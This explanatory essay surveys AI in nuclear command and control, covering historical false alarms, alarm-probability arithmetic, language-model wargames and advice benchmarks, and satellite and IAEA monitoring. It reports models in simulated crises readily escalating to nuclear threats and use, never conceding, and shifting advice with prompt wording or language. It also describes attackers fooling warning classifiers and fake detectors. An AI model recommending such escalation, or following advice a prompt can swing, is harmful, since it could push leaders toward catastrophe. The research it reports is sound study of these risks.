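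Some Chinese writers take false alarms seriously. In 2021, an expert writing in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt it, though they concede that nobody outside China can be very confident about its rules. Daryl Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the armed forces of Russia, China and the United States are racing to put AI into nuclear command and control.

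### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly inserted a training tape that simulated an attack, and the system sent the simulation out through the command network. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, test data got into the live system. Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

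Better pattern recognition would not have caught this fault and might well have made it worse. Designers of training tapes try to make the attack look real, so a good classifier given the same data should have confirmed it. A label showing that the data came from a tape would have helped, as would an automatic comparison with what the sensors were detecting at that moment. The officers made that comparison themselves. Fairly calm relations with the Soviet Union that week also helped, because they made people sceptical from the start.

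There were three false warnings in ten days the next year. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, traces all three to a multiplexer in NORAD's computer system, a component that combines several streams of data for transmission. The warning of 28 May lasted only seconds. The incident of 3 June lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD's computers continuously sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A worn-out 46-cent chip in the multiplexer turned some of the zeros into twos, so the number of missiles displayed varied between command posts and over time.

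Software that looks for faulty equipment could plausibly have caught this fault, since the number of missiles in a real attack does not jump between two and two hundred. But a routine check that each message arrived as the computer had sent it would have been enough, without AI. After 3 June, engineers modified the program to recognise the error if it recurred, but it did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an investigation by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. The Air Force had begun the upgrade in 1968 and expected it to start working in November 1981.

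The alarm of 26 September 1983 is the best case for using AI in missile warning. Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched Minuteman missiles, eventually five of them. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, decided that the system was wrong. He later said the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty", but that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Sankaran writes that Petrov reported the alarm as false, while *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, says he did not report it to his superiors at all. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

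Here the fault did lie in recognising a pattern. A modern classifier trained on many images of sunlit cloud might have rejected the signal. However, the satellite system was new in 1983 and its designers had not anticipated that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, so a classifier trained on the data available then could have made the same mistake with the same high confidence. Petrov's best argument also came from outside the images, since it was about how a government would behave if it wanted to win a nuclear war.

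### How likely an alarm is to be true

The alarm formula shows why Petrov was right to doubt a system that reported such certainty. Take each year as one case, and suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year is 0.1%. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of attacks and produces one serious false alarm every ten years, so that *f* is about 0.1 a year. Then

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0098$$

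An alarm has about a 1% chance of being true. If better software cut false alarms to one every hundred years, that chance would rise to about 9%, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

The chance of attack matters at least as much as the software. The second column gives the figures for a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that year is 10%.

| Serious false alarms | Alarm true, 0.1% yearly chance of attack | Alarm true, 10% yearly chance of attack |
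|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 1% | 52% |
| One in 100 years | 9% | 92% |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why crews have relied so heavily on the political situation when judging alarms. On 5 October 1960, an American crew dismissed an alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. For the same reason, a false alarm during a crisis would be much harder to dismiss.

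Petrov's remark about five missiles fits the same formula. If only one real attack in fifty would begin with so few, *s* is 0.02 for an alarm showing five missiles. With a 0.1% chance of attack and one such false alarm every ten years, the alarm has about a one in 5,000 chance of being true. This reasoning fails if an enemy might deliberately start small, perhaps to destroy a capital or blind the warning network before the main attack.

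"Alarm" here has to mean one that passes the checks at lower levels and reaches senior commanders. The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, counted 20,784 false indications of a missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984, or about seven a day. Operators dismissed nearly all of them quickly, though more than 5% needed a second look. AI could help at this lower level, where there are many examples to learn from, but there are only a handful at the level of the president.

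### Where better software could still fail

A program has no real attack to learn from, so it has to rely on peacetime records. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. In a crisis, forces disperse, radars may face jamming, and both sides may be firing conventional missiles, so a false-positive rate measured in peacetime may no longer hold. Chatham House notes that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, even though human operators were in the loop. Sankaran suggests training software on past false alarms. That could help it recognise a repeat, but those alarms had causes as different as a tape, a chip and sunlit clouds, and the next serious fault may well resemble none of them.

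Cruise missiles and bombers are hard to confirm with both satellite and radar because they give off far less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow ballistic paths. Many can also carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A Chinese expert whom Richter and Tom cite argued in 2022 that nobody can tell which kind a Tomahawk cruise missile carries once it is in the air. A program could therefore identify the missile perfectly without determining whether its warhead is nuclear. Solid-fuel missiles, which North Korea increasingly relies on, also give less warning before a launch because crews do not have to fuel them first.

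An enemy may also try to deceive the system. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes an attacker who causes repeated false alarms until warning crews become reluctant to declare an emergency, or who persuades them that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. Software could be vulnerable to similar tricks, because an attacker who learns what a classifier rejects can try to make a real missile look like that.

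Combining data from two sensors can weaken the protection that having two is supposed to provide. Richter and Tom explain that when software merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment, operators may no longer be able to trace which sensor detected what. One bad input could then produce a high-confidence result that looks like agreement between the sensors. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 both arose in the computers behind the sensors, so an extra satellite would not have prevented them. If a system has one false alarm every ten years, and one in twenty of those arises after the data streams are combined, adding sensors cannot make false alarms rarer than one in 200 years.

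A safer design would keep a separate assessment for each type of sensor and show operators the raw data behind each one. Richter and Tom say that evidence of such "dual algorithms" in China would make them think a two-sensor rule there more likely. In a War on the Rocks scenario, an American sergeant checks every alarm against his sensor's settings and raw output, then has to deal with a warning from new machine-learning tools. His habit would have helped in all three historical cases, but he can keep it only if the new tools still let him see the raw data.

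Even software that works as intended could increase the danger if a government uses its success to justify a faster launch. The yearly risk of a war from a false alarm is roughly the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. Suppose false alarms come once in ten years and a leader would act on one in a thousand. The risk is then one in 10,000 a year. Now suppose new software makes false alarms ten times rarer, but the government trusts its warnings more and adopts launch on warning, so the leader would act on one in fifty. The risk doubles to one in 5,000 a year. Richter and Tom's account of China is worrying because it describes optimism about AI alongside an effort to react faster.

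### Limiting AI to checking and delaying

Sankaran proposes using AI to look for evidence that an alarm is false, rather than to help the military confirm an attack faster. The software would draw on sources beyond the warning sensors. It might check whether test data had entered the network, whether the sun was at an angle that could mislead the sensors, or whether the rest of the enemy's forces were behaving as they would in a war. It could recommend waiting to commanders, but could not raise an alarm or recommend a launch.

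Simple arithmetic supports this idea. Suppose the checker catches 90% of false alarms but wrongly disputes 5% of real ones. If there is one false alarm every ten years, about 1% of all alarms would be true, compared with 8.6% of the alarms the checker doesn't dispute. That is nearly as high as if the checker never disputed a real attack. Wrongly disputing a real attack would also do relatively little harm if enough submarines survived to retaliate. The harm could be much greater for a country whose missiles sit mostly in silos, and its generals would probably resist any program that could delay them.

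However, if an objection from the checker makes an attack seem less likely, the absence of one must make it seem more likely. In the example, an alarm that passes the check is almost nine times as likely to be true as before, yet it is still probably false. A president who heard only that the AI had found nothing wrong might launch more readily than one who had no AI. The checker would therefore have to report the remaining chance of error along with its result. An enemy planning a real attack would also have a strong reason to try to trigger the checker's objections.

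Kimball proposes technical talks among the nuclear powers on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. That change would need no AI, and it would help with unforeseen faults because governments could wait to see whether any warheads landed before deciding how to respond.

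## Crisis simulation and advice to leaders

More time to decide helps only if leaders use it well, and large language models might help them do so. Before making a threat, a government could test it on a model playing the opponent's leader. It could also ask a model to list options, look for terms that both sides might accept, or translate and authenticate messages on a crisis line. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he adds that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions.

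### An imagined crisis

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a simple version, in which an American staff officer gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. A fuller system might work as follows.

Two nuclear-armed countries, Arden and Breck, both claim a strait. An explosion sinks an Arden patrol ship there, killing 31 sailors, and Breck denies responsibility. Six hours later, satellites show Breck's mobile missile launchers leaving their bases.

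Arden's staff write a briefing for the model. It lists what they know and how sure they are. For example, they are certain that an explosion sank the ship, and they think a Breck mine probably caused the explosion. The briefing also describes both sides' forces, quotes what each government has said, and sets out the president's aims, which are to prevent a second attack and keep the strait open without a war. Software may add passages from stored documents, such as Breck's nuclear doctrine. An instruction then tells the model to advise the president and present four options.

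To predict Breck's replies, the staff set up another copy of the model, give it only what Breck's leader would know, and have it respond to each option 100 times. The president receives something like this (the figures are invented):

| Option | Main danger | Runs in which Breck escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a joint inquiry and keep ships away for 48 hours | Looks weak at home | 5 of 100 |
| Send warships to the strait | Another clash at sea | 38 of 100 |
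| Put nuclear forces on alert | Breck expects a first strike | 57 of 100 |
| Bomb the port that Breck's minelayers use | Kills Breck's sailors, may hit missile launchers nearby | 91 of 100 |

The figures in the last column can't be treated as probabilities, because all 100 runs use the same model and the same briefing, so an error in either affects every run. A thousand more runs would make the figures more precise but would not correct such an error. The wording of the briefing may also have settled in advance the most important question, which is whether Breck moved its launchers to fire them or to protect them from attack. For example, an officer who writes that Breck has "deployed" them is suggesting an answer.

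Kimball worries in Arms Control Today that commanders under pressure will pick from such a menu and neglect more creative solutions. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because the United States secretly promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. The first days of discussion in Washington had mostly been about air strikes, invasions and blockades.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

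Armed forces publish almost nothing about how well such systems work, so most of the evidence comes from invented crises. The best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a threat to overthrow the government and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

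On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numerical values Payne used for scoring.

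Press reports disagreed about what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says that the models threatened nuclear strikes, while Computer Weekly says first that they launched strikes and then that they engaged in "nuclear signalling". Payne's paper gives a 95% figure for both signalling and use. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for military targets in or near the fighting, also in 20 of the 21.

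The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high because it counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, including two threats against cities that a player could make before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. Random accidents could also turn a threat into a strike. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

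| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of action that an accident escalated to all-out war. Threats mostly failed, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The most conciliatory action any of them took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

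### Why the models escalated

The rules explain much of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear exchanges destroyed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models were not shown these formulas, but they were shown how territory changed after each turn.

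Some briefings pushed in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told each leader that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, so a leader who launched a nuclear attack was close to following instructions.

Deadlines seem to have mattered too. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. With deadlines, the median of the highest escalation levels it reached in each game rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to somewhere between a threat against cities and a final warning. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Even so, if Arden's staff write "we must act by midnight" in a briefing, they might get different advice than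 if they leave out the time.

Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He had no human players to compare them with, and people in a wargame don't face real annihilation either. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American wargames and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. So the absence of real danger can't fully explain the models' behavior, though the human players had different rules and briefings from the models.

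Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that Payne's study had not been peer reviewed. The study included only 21 games, so its estimates of the differences between models are rough, and the companies have since released newer models. The experiment is good evidence that these three models would escalate rather than concede in a contest that rewarded escalation, but it is little evidence of how often a government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons.

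### Earlier experiments and comparisons with people

Researchers had seen escalation in older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 types of action for each country, and each simulation was run ten times. According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and they escalated in no predictable pattern. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts this design to study legal risk and moral harm in models' military choices.

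Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how models and 214 national-security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options available. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of MBA students who had played four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. Both the models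 and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The students weren't experienced crisis managers, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong.

### How stable the advice is

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS, is the largest test so far. The researchers asked eight models to advise a named country in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers changed the country and added or removed sentences about the danger, then asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

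Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Nobody can say whether 22% is too high without answers from human experts to the same questions.

The inconsistency is more troubling. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although nothing had changed except the order of the options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of runs. If five of Arden's officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets that advice is

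$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

An officer who already wanted to threaten Breck could then show the president a printout in support.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike did. Those sentences raised the share of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points at most. Averaged over all models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy, since nuclear doctrines differ. In an earlier study by Jensen and colleagues that Elbaum and Panter describe, though, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. Different models and questions could explain the reversal, but it is a good reason not to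 treat either result as a fixed national bias.

The language a model reasons in can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as adviser to Alpha, a fictional country that alone had nuclear weapons. The model made one decision, in the last of ten rounds, on a scale from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and the instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians. In one version, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Touchent ran every version 30 times per model in each of four languages.

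Even with victory assured, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and 97% of Japanese runs. Four other models also launched in most runs in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs but no Japanese ones. In a follow-up test, Touchent kept the English prompt and told Sonnet which language to write its analysis in. Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to use Japanese and 93% when told to use English. The instruction to use English had nothing to do with strategy, but it more than doubled the original 40% rate.

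In the English runs with victory assured, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the other 17. A supporter of compassionate AI could see this as a reason to make models consider the victims. The evidence is weak, because Touchent chose the words after reading the answers, and concern for victims may have accompanied restraint without causing it. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese, and its reasoning didn't mention victims, only that a launch was unnecessary. Adding a casualty estimate to half the prompts would be a better test.

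### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played leaders, while those of Jensen and colleagues gave advice. It would be easy to conclude that models are safer as advisers, since nuclear use appeared in 95% of Payne's games and under 2% of the benchmark's answers. But these figures count different things. An average game of Payne's contained about 31 choices. If a model used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of choices, the highest rate in the benchmark, and each choice were independent, the share of games with at least one use would be

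$$1 - 0.981^{31} \approx 45\%$$

So a large part of the gap could come from counting games rather than answers. Touchent's models were also advisers, and most of them recommended a launch almost every time. The model's role seems to matter less than what the prompt rewards. Payne and Touchent both set up a contest to win, whereas the benchmark has no score or winner. None of these experiments changed only the role, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

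When an AI is only an adviser, a person still has to act on its answer. These experiments stopped at the model's output, so they didn't measure whether that person would reject bad advice or trust it too much.

### Whether instructions or training help

Elbaum and Panter used the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed to test ways of making a model escalate less. They used one small model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. When they told the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Telling it to balance its aims against the risk of a hostile response reduced the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced it by up to 48%. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation barely reduced the score.

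The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, although there were only about six across the ten ordinary runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model. They acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could score very well. And if a short instruction can make a model more cautious, another can presumably make it less cautious, as Touchent found.

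Training probably matters too. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, the model that escalated most was the only one that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 restrained in games without a deadline, but he has no access to the training, and the restraint largely disappeared when a deadline approached.

### Mediation and crisis lines

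Letting the two sides communicate seems to make war less likely, at least when both are language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst when the roles were reversed. With two players, 65% of games ended in war without communication, compared with 42.5% when the players could exchange messages, even though they could promise peace and then attack. Adding a third player raised the figure to 81%, and telling the players exactly when the game would end raised it to 100%.

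Other researchers are working on AI mediators. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each negotiator before they meet and writes a report for the human mediator. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests AI mediators on disputes in which models play all the parties.

The most encouraging experiment with people concerned domestic politics. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), groups of people in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, and a model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Arden and Breck would be harder to help because they have more reason to deceive a mediator than citizens discussing politics do. Both governments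 have secrets to protect, and neither would readily confide in a system built by the other's companies.

No published experiment appears to show that AI advice made human leaders less likely to escalate a nuclear crisis, or that an AI mediator settled a dispute between states. No one seems to have published a trial of AI on a nuclear crisis line either.

The case for faster communication is still strong. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. They used written messages, partly because speech is easier to misunderstand, and each side wrote in its own language. A language model could give Arden's president a draft translation within seconds, but an error in an important phrase could be dangerous. In 1956, an interpreter translated a remark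 by Khrushchev as "We will bury you", and many Americans heard a threat of war, though he apparently meant that communism would outlast capitalism. A human interpreter should therefore check the draft against the original, especially any threat, condition or offer.

Authentication mostly doesn't need AI. Breck can sign a message with a secret digital key, and Arden can check the signature with a matching public one. If anyone has altered a single character, the check fails. A successful check proves that the message came from someone who holds Breck's key, though not that its contents are true.

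AI could be more useful for judging material that doesn't come over the line, such as the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. But a program that detects fakes makes mistakes, and forgers can test their fakes against it. If a video showed Breck's leader announcing an attack, the safest way to check it would be to ask Breck over the signed line.

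## Monitoring nuclear weapons and materials

A government can lie about how many missiles it has, even in a signed message. For half a century the United States and Russia checked each other's claims under arms-control treaties. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers to carry them. As Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts, each side could also inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

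Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months after New START expired while they discussed a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits, and no negotiations were under way in December. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that a summit in Shenzhen in November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms-control talks.

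### Counting launchers from space

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, proposes replacing on-site inspections with satellite monitoring. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and expose their weapons to each other's satellites at agreed times. Morić and Korda call this planned exposure "cooperative technical means".

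The proposal relies on two kinds of satellite. Optical satellites take the sharpest pictures but need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud.

Launchers are fairly easy to count. Digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, so a row of silos under construction in a desert is hard to miss. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) notes that researchers without access to secret intelligence discovered 320 new silos in China in 2021. Analysts can also use satellite images to count bombers on airfields, submarines in port and mobile launchers at their bases.

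It is harder to tell whether a silo contains a missile. Under the proposal, the inspecting side would name a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as the satellite passed. Commercial pictures that show details about 30 centimetres across may not be good enough. In one picture of open submarine hatches, the five bumps inside could be missile canisters or seals against water. American spy satellites can see details about 10 centimetres across, which would probably be enough in good weather, unless the host had put an inflatable dummy in the silo. Satellites could also watch for missiles being loaded, which takes about 12 hours for one large Russian missile and requires cranes and other vehicles.

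To allow warheads to be counted, the host would remove the cover from a missile's nose and expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellite images could show the number of cones but not whether they held nuclear warheads or were decoys, so the count would set an upper limit on the number of warheads.

Remote checks disturb a base less than visits do, so a treaty could allow more of them. Suppose a share *c* of a country's missiles carry illegal extra warheads, and the other side checks *n* missiles at random. The chance of catching at least one is roughly

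$$1-(1-c)^n$$

If one missile in ten is illegal, 18 checks have an 85% chance of catching one, and 50 checks have a 99.5% chance. If only one in a hundred is illegal, the chances fall to 17% and 39%. These figures assume that a check always reveals the extra warheads, and that the host can't remove them after learning which missile to show and before the satellite arrives. More checks would be very likely to expose a large build-up but would probably still miss a small one.

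### What AI would do, and what stays hidden

AI would have two main jobs in this scheme. It would pick out the aircraft in radar images of airfields, and classify and count the bombers. Once the sky cleared, it would direct an optical satellite to read identification codes painted on them.

The algorithm would also monitor the ground around warhead stores. Satellite radar times each echo so precisely that two passes over undisturbed ground give almost identical results. Tyre tracks make the results differ, even if no satellite was overhead when the truck went by. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that any truck would leave a clear trace. The algorithm would alert an analyst to unexpected changes.

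A trial on a related task suggests how much time such software could save. In 2017, Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to find air-defence missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Searching the images by eye took analysts about 60 hours. With the network flagging likely sites, the search took 42 minutes and was about as accurate, at roughly 90%. But these sites have a distinctive layout, don't move, and were not designed to fool a neural network.

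Satellites cannot see into bunkers. American and independent estimates put Russia's stockpile of non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range weapons, at between 1,000 and 2,000, and that of the United States at about 200. New START never limited these warheads. If Russia moved a few of them in an ordinary truck, radar might show that a vehicle had used the road, but not what it carried.

Morić and Korda's best evidence is that in January 2025, years after the last inspection, the US government still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits. The same government report said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Both findings are roughly what we would expect if satellites are good at detecting launchers but bad at detecting warheads. Morić and Korda say in one passage that their scheme could provide the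 same transparency as New START, but elsewhere they concede, much more plausibly, that it would detect less cheating at first.

Small violations matter less than they might seem to, because fifty extra warheads would not let either country destroy the other's submarines. The scheme's drawback is that it shows each side where the other keeps its weapons. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines this trade-off between transparency and security. The trade-off becomes more severe as satellites and AI improve, because an attacker could use the same images that are used for monitoring.

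### Nuclear material and the agency's cameras

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and have promised not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that these countries do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to make a bomb. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb after allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

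Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would take up about 0.4 litres, little more than a drinks can. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year. If the plant's accountants could measure that flow to within 1%, their uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 8 kilograms had disappeared, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the uncertainty (one standard deviation) would have to be about

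$$\frac{8\text{ kg}}{3.3} \approx 2.4\text{ kg}$$

or 0.03% of the yearly flow. More frequent accounts help, because less material passes through between them, but weighing alone can't provide this assurance.

The agency therefore also uses seals and well over a thousand cameras. A camera above a pool of used fuel might take a picture every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, almost all of which show nothing happening. Simple software has long picked out pictures in which something changed, but it also reacts to shadows and workers walking past. Machine learning can be more selective, because developers can train it to recognise the heavy flasks in which fuel leaves the pool. An inspector then checks each movement against the operator's records and investigates any that the operator didn't declare.

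If the software wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, the inspector would have to dismiss about 105 pictures a year for each camera, which is an afternoon's work at most. Measuring how often the software would miss a theft is harder, because developers have plenty of pictures of ordinary fuel movements to test it on but hardly any of someone stealing fuel and trying to hide it from the camera.

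*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes the agency's use of machine learning in monitoring and inspections but doesn't give error rates. It quotes the whole inspection system's target of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, which isn't a measured result for AI. It reports that programs combining heat measurements with AI have shown early promise in analyzing satellite images, although a program has difficulty finding deliberately disguised facilities on its own. Morić and Korda add that the agency uses repeated radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between other observations.

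All of this depends on the state's cooperation. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, so there was no footage from them for an image classifier to analyze. Three years later, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, for months inspectors could not verify where the stockpile was.

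### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, known as the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of the planned stations are already operating. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

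The system first has to detect an event and locate it. Each station records a stream of signals, and the software has to work out which of them came from the same event. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) built NET-VISA, a program that looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals, as well as the lack of signals at stations that should have detected something. It missed about 60% fewer events than the software the organisation was using at the time, and found some that human analysts had missed. The organisation later added it to its analysts' tools.

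The next job is to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, which shakes the ground from side to side much more than an explosion does. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019) trained neural networks on five years of recordings from Utah, where analysts had labelled each event as an earthquake or an explosion. Most of the explosions were at quarries and mines. The networks agreed with the analysts more than 98% of the time, and in most disagreements the analysts were wrong.

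This is among the best results for AI in any of the uses here, but nuclear tests are so rare that false alarms could still far outnumber them. Analysts at the test-ban organisation review tens of thousands of events a year. A 1% error rate on 30,000 events would mean 300 mistakes a year, whereas North Korea, the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, has done so six times in total. A suspicious label is therefore only a reason to look closer. Radioactive xenon drifting from the site could show that an explosion was nuclear, which the vibrations alone cannot do.

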